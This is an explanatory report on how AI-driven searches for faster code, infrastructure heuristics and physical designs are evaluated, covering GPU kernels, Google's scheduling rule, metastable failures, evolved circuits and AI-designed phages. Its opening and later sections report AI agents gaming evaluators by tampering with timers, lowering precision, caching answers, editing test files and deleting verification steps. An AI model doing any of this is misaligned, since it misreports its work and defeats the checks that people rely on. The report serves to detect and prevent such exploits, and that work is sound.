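Developers have since added checks for such tricks. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was to calculate at lower precision than the problem required and convert the answer back. Another 134 submissions replaced the functions that measured time, and 100 hid work in queues that the timer didn't cover. In one subtle case, the kernel did the real calculation on the first pass, which the evaluator checked for correctness, and did nothing on the later passes, which the evaluator timed.

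The checks that caught these submissions included tighter tolerances, a test for altered timing functions and a language model that read the code. The evaluator also moved the inputs to new memory addresses before each run, so that a kernel couldn't recognise an old input by its address and return a saved answer. Some submissions contained ready-made machine code disguised as text, which a reviewer of the source couldn't read. A user can reject any candidate that contains it.

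A kernel's measured time can also be checked against the physical limits of the hardware. The Nvidia chip that Lin and colleagues used can move at most 8 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory. A kernel that has to move 800 million bytes therefore needs at least a tenth of a millisecond, and any shorter time must be wrong. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* rejected kernels that ran more than 10% faster than such a limit. Few exploits were that fast, so a language model that compared each kernel with the reference program did most of the detection. In one set-up, filtering reduced the average speed-up from 5.34 times to 2.85 times.

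Telling the agents not to cheat was much less effective. When the researchers added this instruction to a weaker model's prompt, exploits fell in two of four set-ups and rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95.

The evidence on using a second agent to inspect every passing candidate is also mixed. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, such a reviewer flagged 7.8% of a stronger model's circle-packing programs in one set-up and 16.6% in another, but none of a weaker model's. Each figure averages two runs, and nobody measured how often the reviewer was wrong. The weaker model also served as the reviewer, so it may have missed faults in its own programs, although its runs without a reviewer produced no impossible scores either.

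In the stronger model's unreviewed runs on the 26-circle problem described earlier, some programs reported a sum of radii above 10 billion. The circles are packed into a square with sides of length 1, so their total area can't exceed 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, which limits it to about 2.88. The researchers discarded every score above 3 from the unreviewed runs, and the best remaining score, 2.63599, matched the best from the reviewed runs. This simple limit was as useful as the agent in this case, but it would not have caught a false score of 2.7.

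A reviewer can be right most of the time and still let an exploit win the search. Suppose 145 of 1,000 candidates are exploits, about the rate that Lin and colleagues found, and the reviewer catches 80% of them. The other 29 get through, and if exploits score higher than legitimate programs, the search will choose one of them as the winner. Lange and colleagues found accuracies in this range for ordinary code faults. They tuned three language-model verifiers to detect faults in compilation, memory access and numerical results. On sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, the verifiers were 82%, 80% and 73% accurate. Verifiers this accurate can save time by screening out hopeless candidates, but their approval isn't enough to certify a winner.

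*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that, on programming-contest problems, a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases and held-out tests added very little. Agents in that study could cheat by writing the expected answers into their code or by editing the test files, and a reader can often spot both. A slight numerical error that appears only at unusual input sizes is harder to spot, and new tests may expose it. But new inputs don't help detect a kernel that tampers with the clock, so a kernel needs both a reviewer and new tests.

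### What formal verification leaves out

Formal verification replaces tests on a sample of inputs with a proof that the program meets its specification on every allowed input. This would close the largest gap in ordinary testing, but its value depends on the specification. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, the fastest program that meets it returns an empty list. Also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules this out, but still allows a program that uses far too much memory.

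The proof also assumes that the surrounding software behaves as expected. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems for coordinating many computers, whose developers had proved them correct. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some could crash a server or give users wrong results.

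The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had verified, so the proofs had worked. The 16 bugs they did find clustered at the boundary between verified code and everything else, and the testing tool they built for that boundary could detect 13 of them. Users of verified code should therefore concentrate their tests there, where the proof gives no protection.

Searching for faster code adds a problem that those developers did not face. Programs often contain extra checks for inputs that should never occur. If the specification excludes those inputs, a search can delete the checks to gain a little speed, and the program will still have a valid proof. It remains correct for its specified use but becomes more fragile outside it.

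Most search-found kernels don't have such a proof. Gorantala and colleagues say that automatically checking whether an evolved program does the same as the original is an unsolved research problem, so they have a programmer review each winning program before it goes into their library. Small functions are an exception because a computer can try every possible input. A function that takes two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 of them.

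### Reuse outside the tested range

One of AlphaEvolve's encryption speed-ups depends on a narrow range of inputs. The original kernel converted its inputs to a different number format before multiplying them. AlphaEvolve removed the conversion, which cut the running time from 6.29 to 3.35 milliseconds. The change is safe because the inputs in this encryption scheme are always whole numbers from 0 to 255, which the remaining 16-bit format can represent exactly. That format rounds 257 to 256, so the kernel could give wrong answers without any error message in a program with larger inputs.

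The Ariane 5 rocket failed in a similar way on its first flight, on June 4, 1996. Its navigation unit used software from the earlier Ariane 4, which converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, a format that can hold numbers only up to 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value always stayed below that limit. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast, and the value became too large to convert.

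The unit shut down. Its backup ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted the unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at a height of about 3,700 metres.

The inquiry board, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the developers had protected four of seven such conversions against overflow and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor. Leaving them unprotected was reasonable for Ariane 4, and a search that scored code for speed on Ariane 4's flight data would have favoured it too. On Ariane 5, the calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Nobody had tested the unit with the new rocket's expected flight path, which would have exposed the fault.

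### When a component is closed

A program run only for its output is closed if the user checks the output independently, gives the program only the access it needs and deletes it afterwards. The user also needs good reason to trust the sandbox, and stronger reason if the searcher is capable of attacking it.

For a component that becomes part of a larger program, the conditions are stricter:

- The user has written down the inputs, hardware and software versions that the component is for, and has tests or a proof that cover the whole range. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes a formal language for such statements. It requires tests on input sizes that the search never saw, to catch a kernel that works only at the benchmarked sizes. It also acknowledges that a contract can't eliminate reward hacking.
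- The surrounding program detects inputs outside that range and hands them to a trusted older version. Detection alone isn't enough, as Ariane 5 showed when its navigation unit detected the error and shut down.
- The permissions that the component had in the sandbox also apply in use.
- Someone has measured any other effect that matters, such as timing where the component handles secrets, or memory where the device has little to spare.
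- The measured speed is physically possible, and a reviewer independent of the search has read the source code.

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule comes close to meeting these conditions for the kernel it was written for, leaving aside the effects of faster training. An unfamiliar matrix shape would probably slow the calculation. The encryption kernel without its conversion step meets the conditions only while every input is between 0 and 255. If someone copies either component into another program, it is open there until someone checks the conditions again.

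## Heuristics that run shared infrastructure

A faulty component mostly harms the program that contains it, but an infrastructure heuristic serves many users at once, so each decision for one user changes what is left for the others. Engineers usually score these heuristics by replaying old records through a simulator. A replay can measure efficiency well, but it leaves out how people and other programs respond once the heuristic is running.

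### Google's scheduling rule

Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processors and memory, and a machine can run out of one while plenty of the other remains. The leftover is *stranded* because no new job can use it.

Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve to look for a better way to choose machines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The winning rule is a single formula:

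**score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)**

Borg combines this score with its other objectives and favours the machines that score highest. The first two terms favour machines with more free resources. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so a machine scores better if its free resources are in the same proportions as the job's requirements.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 40 processors and 20 gigabytes free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and the score is about −9. The job goes to A and leaves exactly enough room for another like it. On B, it would have left 36 processors with only 4 gigabytes of memory, stranding most of them.

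The evaluator replayed snapshots of past workloads and capacity from across Google's data centres. The team tested the winning rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used. It then installed the rule everywhere, and the measured result matched the simulator's. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that the rule had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

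Few search-found artifacts have such good evidence behind their scores. The formula ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine without room for it. The team chose the formula over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do. They can see, for example, that it has no term for electricity use.

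### What a replay leaves out

A replay holds every job's request fixed, although users could change their requests under a new rule. According to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025), users overestimate the resources they need in over 90% of cases, and some waste up to 98% of what they request. If a better rule makes room for jobs sooner, users have even less reason to trim their requests, and the excess could offset part of the gain. Measurements after deployment would include this response, but combined with the effects of many other things.

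Borg makes use of padded reservations by lending the unused resources to low-priority jobs, which it evicts when the original task needs the resources back (*A Reference Architecture for Datacenter Scheduling*, 2018). A rule that fits more reservations onto each machine could therefore cause more evictions when demand is high, and a score based on stranded capacity would not count them.

Past records are also unlikely to contain rare overloads. If a kind of overload happens once every five years on average, a month of records has about a one in sixty chance of including it. Even if the records did include it, they would show how it developed under the old rule. Under a new rule, different machines would fill up first, and users would resend different requests.

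The third gap is that the score doesn't measure how the recovered capacity is used. Novikov and colleagues describe the benefit as more tasks on the same equipment, but the score would have been the same if Google had instead bought fewer machines or kept the capacity in reserve. It would also have been the same whether the extra tasks were web searches or AI training. A better simulator can't close this gap, because how the capacity is used depends on a decision that managers have yet to make.

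### Spanner and the electricity grid

Two results from 2026 extend the method to storage and power. Spanner, a Google database, writes new data in small sorted files and later merges them into larger ones, so it writes the same data several times. Write amplification is the amount it writes to storage divided by the amount users asked it to write. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's new merging rules reduced this ratio by 20%, which would lower a ratio of 10 to 8.

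Merging files less often can lower write amplification, but it leaves more files to search for each read and keeps outdated copies for longer. A score based on write amplification alone would still improve. Anyone copying the approach would therefore also need to measure read speed and disk space. InfoQ (2026) lists a 9% cut in storage footprint next to the Spanner result, but that figure is for the size of software and came from ideas for improving compilers.

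The grid result concerns the AC optimal power flow problem of deciding how much each power station should generate, and at what voltage, to meet demand as cheaply as possible without overloading any line. A neural network can produce an answer quickly, but the answer often breaks a physical limit, and other software then has to repair it. AlphaEvolve helped raise the share of the network's answers that were feasible, and so needed no repair, from 14% to over 88%.

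The reported measure is feasibility, which doesn't show how close the answers come to the lowest cost. An operator can check each answer against the grid's equations before using it, so a single infeasible answer is fairly harmless. The equations don't cover how power station owners would change their prices once they learned which stations the new method tends to choose. Google has reported better answers from a model but hasn't reported savings on a working grid.

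### What searches do to simulators

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that AI search suits performance problems in computer systems because a simulator can run each candidate on a standard workload and measure the result. Their searches beat the best human designs on several tasks, usually within hours and for tens of dollars. But the same experiments show that a search can easily produce misleading simulator results.

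One task was to improve a team of AI agents that write software together. The score penalised several kinds of failure, including verification failures. One version of the search removed the verifying agent, and the share of programs that worked fell to 30%. It had been 40% before any search and 53% with the previous version.

The team's follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes more exploits across ten case studies. One task was to balance work among a language model's "experts", the sections that each process some of its input. A candidate achieved excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. In a task about sending data to several data centres, a candidate left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%. In a third task, a candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and kept running.

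The last two exploits occurred when the search could rewrite whole files. The team therefore recommends starting with edits to marked sections, a limit much like the one on Google's scheduling formula.

Overfitting was a separate problem in one case study, which looked for rules for using spot instances, cloud machines that a provider sells cheaply but can take back at any time. Rules that the search had tested against a single pattern of availability did worse on other patterns, and a more varied set of records reduced the problem. The savings also depended on how much feedback the search received. When it received only the total cost, the winning rule cut costs by 7.7%. Details of the five worst cases raised the saving to 13.0%, but a full breakdown of every case lowered it to 10.2%, which the team attributes to overfitting.

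More records won't help if the simulator is too simple. Cheng and colleagues point out that the accuracy a simulator needs depends partly on the solutions the search explores. A simulator may be accurate enough to compare rules people would design but not the rules a search finds. For example, the simulator for scheduling database transactions assumes every operation takes one unit of time. In that simulator, a search beat the best known method by 60% when it could see all the transactions in advance. Real operations take different lengths of time, so the gain on a real database could be much smaller.

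The team suggests a series of evaluators that starts with a quick cost estimate, moves through more detailed simulators and ends with the real system. Such a series becomes more important as searches get stronger. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) improved scores on four of the same tasks by an average of 20.6% without changing the evaluators. Its best run on one task scored three times as high as before, but an earlier candidate for that task had deleted the memory limit, so a user should audit the new winner before relying on it.

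### When adoption changes the thing measured

Even a perfect simulator of last month's workload can be wrong about next month's, because the new rule affects the workload. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this effect in *Performative Prediction*, where they call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcomes it is about. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower may default, it will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

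Let θ be a model and D(θ) the data that arise once people use it. A *stable point* is a model θ that fits D(θ) better than any other model does, so retraining on D(θ) would return the same model. The *performative optimum*, which can be a different model, is the one with the lowest error when each model is tested on the data its own use would produce.

Adding numbers to their coin-tossing example shows why. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening when the published forecast is 50%, and every 10 points added to the forecast raise the chance by 2 points. A forecaster who studies the old data publishes 70%, and the true chance becomes 74%. The next forecast is 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%. The forecasts settle at the stable point of 75%, where forecast and chance agree.

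But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, even though the event then happens only about 77% of the time. That forecast is overconfident, but it makes the event more certain and therefore easier to predict. An optimizer that accounts for its own influence can therefore improve its score by changing people's behaviour instead of predicting it more accurately.

A scheduling rule, like a forecast, can change the data it is later judged on if users adapt to it. Engineers who repeat the search on each new set of records are retraining, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such forecasts, describes the same cycle of deployment, changed environment and new data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the error function is smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with enough curvature, and if small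 changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. A search over programs has no such guarantee, because changing one character can change every decision.

Reaching a stable point doesn't mean that users are better off. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End by one of two routes:

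- The northern route has a narrow road from Start to North, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and then a wide road to End, which always takes 45 minutes.
- The southern route has a wide road from Start to South, which always takes 45 minutes, and then a narrow road to End, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers.

The drivers split evenly, and each takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then someone opens a link from North to South that takes no time to cross. A driver who uses both narrow roads and the link needs 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. An evaluator that tested the link on recorded traffic, one driver at a time, would report that it shortens everybody's trip by 25 minutes.

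Every driver then switches. Each narrow road now carries all 4,000 drivers and takes 40 minutes, so everyone's journey takes 80 minutes, 15 more than before. The new pattern is stable because going back to either old route would take a driver 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

A central dispatcher could avoid this by sending exactly 500 drivers over the link, but the average journey would still take 64.7 minutes, a saving of about 19 seconds. Borg is such a dispatcher, since it assigns jobs to machines. The danger is greater where users respond to a rule with their own choices, such as which data centre to use, when to submit work or how much to request.

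### Failures that outlast their cause

Some overloads continue after whatever started them has stopped. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, call these *metastable failures* and describe them as outliers because "nothing in the past points to their possibility". They are therefore especially hard to find by replaying past events.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studies 22 real failures at 11 organisations, 21 from public reports and one from inside Twitter. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. Outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days. Because public reports often lack detail, the researchers had to use judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. The cases show that metastable failures are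 widespread, but not how often they occur.

In more than half of the cases, retries kept the failure going. A model in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how. A server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The client resends every unanswered request every four steps. A brief surge in demand creates a backlog. Once more than 20 requests are overdue, the client sends more than five retries per step, which exceeds the server's spare capacity. The backlog then keeps growing even after demand returns to 30, because the server spends much of its time on duplicates.

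By the same arithmetic, a gain in efficiency can make such a failure more likely. Suppose a better rule lets the operator run the server at 34 requests per step instead of 30. The server does 13% more work, but a backlog of just over four overdue requests is now enough to trigger the failure. A replay without a surge would record only the extra work.

Huang and colleagues note that operators run their systems in a vulnerable state all the time because it is more efficient. In their example, a database can answer 300 requests a second, and adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. A search that scores only efficiency tends to use up this kind of safety margin. This is a negative correlation between the score and what it leaves out, as in the selection formula given earlier.

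Testing a rule by itself may not reveal the danger either. Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace metastable failures to parts that each restore order alone but disturb one another when combined. Resending lost requests and answering requests in the order they arrive are each sensible, but together they cause a metastable failure. In another case, a server-management system at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users made the number of active servers swing up and down.

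These failures are easier to anticipate than the phrase about the past suggests. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) thinks that Bronson and colleagues overstate how new the idea is, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research know such problems well. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and imitation services to predict when a service is vulnerable. An engineer who adds artificial surges to a simulator, and models what clients do when they get no answer, can therefore find dangers that past records don't contain. The remedy can also be simple, as in the retry model, where the server can avoid the failure by answering original requests before retries.

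### The training loop

Gains in infrastructure can also feed back into the search that found them. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, and a matrix kernel it found cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

This gain can't grow much, because the old kernel probably used only about 5% of training time. To keep the loop going, the search has to find new things to speed up. If it found another 1% in every round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. In 2025, AlphaEvolve's developers said such a loop takes months. At three months a round, halving the time would take about 17 years.

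Saving engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to tune kernels from weeks to days. In 2026 they added that it had found better rules for what to keep in a cache in two days, when similar work had taken months, and that Google regularly used it to help design its next AI chips. The 1% measures only one part of the loop, and nobody has published a figure for how much these savings together speed up Gemini's development.

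As with the capacity the scheduling rule recovered, the score doesn't determine whether Google uses the saved training time to finish sooner, spend less or train a larger model. A company concerned about the pace of AI development has to decide separately how much of each saving may go to training.

### Releasing a heuristic in stages

People still decide whether to install what a search finds. InfoQ quotes the software company JetBrains as saying engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". They can release a heuristic in four steps, each of which exposes or prevents different problems.

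The first step is *shadow running*. The new rule receives live requests and makes decisions, but the system carries out only the old rule's decisions. Engineers can see whether the new rule crashes, takes too long or makes strange choices when live inputs differ from the old records. They can't see the consequences of its choices, because none of those choices takes effect. Users are still responding to the old rule, and its decisions still determine how full the machines get.

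A *small staged rollout* comes next, in which the new rule takes over a few machines or users at first and then gradually more. This reveals faults on real equipment and direct effects on the jobs involved, but it is much less useful for rare events. If an overload starts somewhere in the fleet once a year on average, a two-week trial on 1% of the machines has about a one in 2,600 chance of covering the time and place where it starts.

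A staged rollout can also give the wrong answer if engineers compare only the people who have the new rule with those who don't. Suppose the road authority in Braess's example opens the link to a growing share of drivers, while the others split evenly between the old routes:

| Share with access | Journey with the link | Journey without it | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65 minutes | 65 minutes |
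| 1% | 40.4 minutes | 65.2 minutes | 65.0 minutes |
| 25% | 50 minutes | 70 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 75 minutes | 67.5 minutes |
| Everyone | 80 minutes | – | 80 minutes |

At every stage of the trial, drivers with access to the link do better than drivers without it, so the usual comparison makes opening it to more people look beneficial. The harm appears only in the average for all drivers, and only after more than a quarter of them have access. Engineers therefore need to measure the whole system at each stage and pause long enough for users to adapt.

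The third step is to set *limits* outside the heuristic and keep them in place after the rollout. A limit might reserve 10% of capacity for surges, cap the number of retries or stop the rule from moving too many jobs at once. Limits mainly block effects, though repeatedly reaching one is also a warning sign. They don't protect against harms that nobody thought to limit. If Google keeps an adequate reserve, how it uses the recovered capacity is probably the largest effect of its scheduling rule that is neither scored nor blocked.

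The last step is to prepare and practise a *rollback* to the old rule. A rollback can show whether the new rule caused a problem, because the problem should disappear if it did. That test fails for a metastable failure, which continues after its trigger has gone. Huang and colleagues list a 2011 outage at Amazon Web Services that began with a network configuration change. Engineers reversed the change, but they also had to turn away some load, add capacity and change policies, and the outage lasted almost 67 hours. A planned rollback therefore needs a way to shed load as well as a copy of the old rule. It also needs spare machines if other teams have started to use the capacity that the new rule freed.

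## Designs that are built or grown

Engineers can switch off a bad scheduling rule and go back to the old one. A physical design has no effect until it is built or grown, and the result has properties that don't appear in the design file, such as the heat it gives off or, for a virus, the offspring it produces.

An evaluator can score such a design by simulating the object, or people can build the object and measure what it does. Simulation is practical to repeat thousands of times, but it leaves out any physics the programmers didn't include, so a design that scores well may fail when built. A test of the built object includes all the physics, even unknown effects, but only under the conditions of that test, so a design that passes may work only because of something in the laboratory. Many projects search by simulation and then build the best designs to check them.

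### A circuit that depended on its chip

The best-known search by physical test produced a circuit that tells two tones apart, square waves of about 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections a computer can change. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

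The chip had 64 rows of 64 cells, and the search could use only a 10-by-10 corner. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass signals on. A string of 1,800 bits fixed the settings of all 100 cells. Thompson did not allow a clock or an external timing component, which an engineer would normally add because a signal crosses a cell in under 5 nanoseconds and one cycle of the slower tone takes 200,000 times that long.

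The search kept a population of 50 circuits. For each one, a computer loaded the settings onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. The score was the difference between the averages for the two tones. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best of the first 50 random circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

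To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program hold cells at fixed values, one after another, and check whether the circuit got worse. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed. Some of those 32 had no chain of connections leading to the output, yet fixing one of them badly damaged the circuit's performance. The cell probably affected its neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears on a circuit diagram.

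The circuit also depended on temperature. During the search, the chip's case was at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output began to flicker for one of the two tones. The circuit could measure time only by the delays in its own components, which change with temperature.

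No two chips are exactly alike, so a circuit like this might fail on another chip of the same model. Thompson tested a milder change by moving the final population to a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit was therefore closed for use in one corner of one chip between about 26 and 36°C, and its score was no evidence of how it would behave on other chips.

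The paper proposes testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and basing its score on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. But a circuit that works under all these conditions may have to do without the tricks that made the first one so small.

### An oscillator that was really a radio

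*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that made more use of the laboratory than anyone intended. The task was to connect ten transistors so that they produced a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that normally set the frequency. Ten of the 20 runs came within 1% of that frequency.

Some other circuits had high scores but did not oscillate steadily. They used metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, picking up radio signals from computers in the room and amplifying them. The evaluator sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were stable for that long. It also rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, because a search that rewarded only true oscillation was unlikely to get started. No reviewer of the circuit diagram would have spotted this evaluator exploit, because it depended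 on signals from outside the circuit.

Even circuits that oscillated could depend on their surroundings. A few stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the settings restored the oscillation with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, circuits had included the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their wiring and failed without it. Swapping the transistors for others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%.

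Bird and Layzell report that a simulation of the oscillators did not oscillate, although it included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected. Simulation is therefore a poor way to confirm a design found by physical search, because the design may rely on something the simulator omits. They see this as an advantage of physical search. Whoever writes a simulator decides in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect the object, so a simulated search could not have produced a radio unless someone had included radio signals in the simulation.

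That restriction partly protects a user who wants a predictable product, because a simulated search can't exploit an effect that is missing from the simulator. But the search can't avoid such an effect either, and it may still affect the built object.

### An antenna that worked in space

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed a small antenna with a wide beam and a wide frequency range. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes two search programs that evolved designs in computer simulation, one limited to unbranched wires and one that allowed branches. The researchers built and tested the best antenna from each. The two performed about as well as each other and as the antenna that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues had earlier identified the contractor's antenna as a quadrifilar helix, a conventional type with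 four spiral wires.

The mission's requirements changed while the first evolved antennas were being tested for flight, so their good scores were for a use that no longer existed. The team made small changes to the search programs, mostly to how they scored designs, and within a month had built and tested prototypes of two new antennas. Three copies of one flew between March and June 2006 and became the first evolved hardware in space.

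This design still worked when it moved from simulator to spacecraft, for reasons that didn't apply to Thompson's circuit. A wire antenna's behaviour depends mainly on its shape and the metal around it, and engineers know the equations well. The search ran entirely in simulation, so it couldn't tune the antenna to one sample of wire or to the equipment in one room. Physical tests then covered much of what the simulator left out. The design was also used narrowly, in three copies on one short mission.

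### What digital design rules block

Thompson's chip was digital, meaning that its groups of transistors normally switch fully on or fully off. The search connected them in ways that left them free to do other things, so the resulting circuit wasn't digital. Thompson explains that nobody could design a large circuit while tracking every electrical interaction in it, so engineers divide it into parts, restrict how the parts may affect one another, and treat each part as a simple block in a larger design.

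The restrictions remove many of the routes by which one part of a chip can disturb another. Suppose a chip treats any voltage below 0.8 volts as a 0 and any voltage above 2 volts as a 1. If a neighbouring wire adds a tenth of a volt to a signal of 0.3 volts, the signal still counts as 0 and the disturbance goes no further. A clock similarly prevents small differences in delay from affecting the result, because each part reads its inputs only when the clock ticks, after the signals have settled. The evolved tone circuit had no clock and had many feedback loops, which a digital designer would have forbidden or controlled.

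AlphaEvolve's circuit for Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's AI chips, stayed within these rules. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve rewrote an arithmetic circuit described in Verilog, a standard chip-design language, and removed bits it didn't need. For example, the product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits in 16 bits. If a circuit carries 20 bits for that product, the top four are always zero, and a designer can remove them without changing any answer.

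The new circuit had to pass checks that it still worked. Trying every input is often impossible. Two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 585 years. Chip designers can instead use software that proves two circuits give the same output for every input.

Novikov and colleagues report that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described a circuit AlphaEvolve had proposed for the next generation of TPUs as "counterintuitive yet efficient". If a strange-looking circuit is proved to compute the same function as a familiar one, its answers are just as trustworthy. The strangeness of the tone circuit was a better reason for concern, because the only evidence that it worked was its past performance.

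Several physical effects remain, since such a proof covers only the function:

- **Timing.** Suppose a clock ticks once every nanosecond, and the slowest chain of gates takes 0.9 nanoseconds to settle. If heat slows the gates by 15%, the chain takes 1.035 nanoseconds and the next part may read a wrong value. The logic is still correct, but the chip's answer isn't.
- **Power and heat.** A circuit with fewer bits probably uses less power, so in the TPU case the unscored effect most likely improves with the score. A search that bought speed with extra hardware could do the opposite.
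- **Use.** The chip will train and run AI models, and no check on its arithmetic covers what those models do.

Engineers can add some of these effects to the score. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) uses language models to evolve the software that places a circuit's parts on an FPGA and routes the wires between them. The search has to balance signal delay, wire length and the software's own running time, but power isn't one of these objectives.

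Design can also make an effect less harmful. *Efficient implementation of GALS systems over commercial synchronous FPGAs* (2008) reports a test of a circuit whose parts coordinate without a shared clock. When the researchers made the cooling fan fail, the circuit slowed down as it warmed up, so it produced less heat and settled at a steady temperature. A fixed clock would have kept driving the circuit at full speed.

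### Viruses that a model designed

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, used the AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write the complete genomes of new phages. The models work much like language models but generate DNA instead of text. The team's paper, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, first appeared in September 2025 and was published in *Science* in August 2026. They started from ΦX174, a phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and has only about 5,400 letters of DNA. Their purpose was medical, since phages might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

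King developed the computer-based part of the evaluation, which compared the generated genomes with traits the team wanted, based on ΦX174 and its relatives, and reduced thousands of candidates to a number the team could afford to make, according to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026). Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the team successfully made 285 of the designs for the physical test, and 16 of them produced phages that reproduced and killed bacteria.

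About 94% of the genomes that passed the computer's checks and reached the laboratory failed there. *From prompts to genomes* (2026) distinguishes a fluent genome, which looks like a natural one, from a feasible one, whose parts can copy themselves, pack into a virus and work inside a host. The computer's checks measured fluency much better than feasibility. CAS, a scientific information service, points out that this gap gets more expensive for longer genomes, because the number of designs that people have to build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing them.

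A phage that works but also does something nobody tested for is a greater concern than one that doesn't work, which is harmless. Some of the new phages outcompeted ΦX174, and a mixture of the 16 killed *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174. CAS adds that a comparable mixture of natural phages couldn't do that. But a laboratory test covers only the bacteria in the dish, and only for as long as the test lasts. A phage used as medicine would meet the other bacteria in a patient's body, and its descendants would keep changing.

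Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, reports that the new phages are more than 90% similar to known ones and dangerous only to *E. coli*. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) argues that this similarity makes "novel" an exaggeration. The essay compares the result to training a language model on many copies of one poem, asking it for a poem on the same subject, and getting a reworded version. If that is right, the experiment is weaker evidence that AI can design viruses unlike any in nature. The similarity also makes these particular phages safer, because biologists know a lot about their relatives, though eukaryote still wants this line of research to stop. *From prompts to genomes* notes that comparison with relatives becomes less informative as designs move further from nature, which increases the need for laboratory and safety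 tests.

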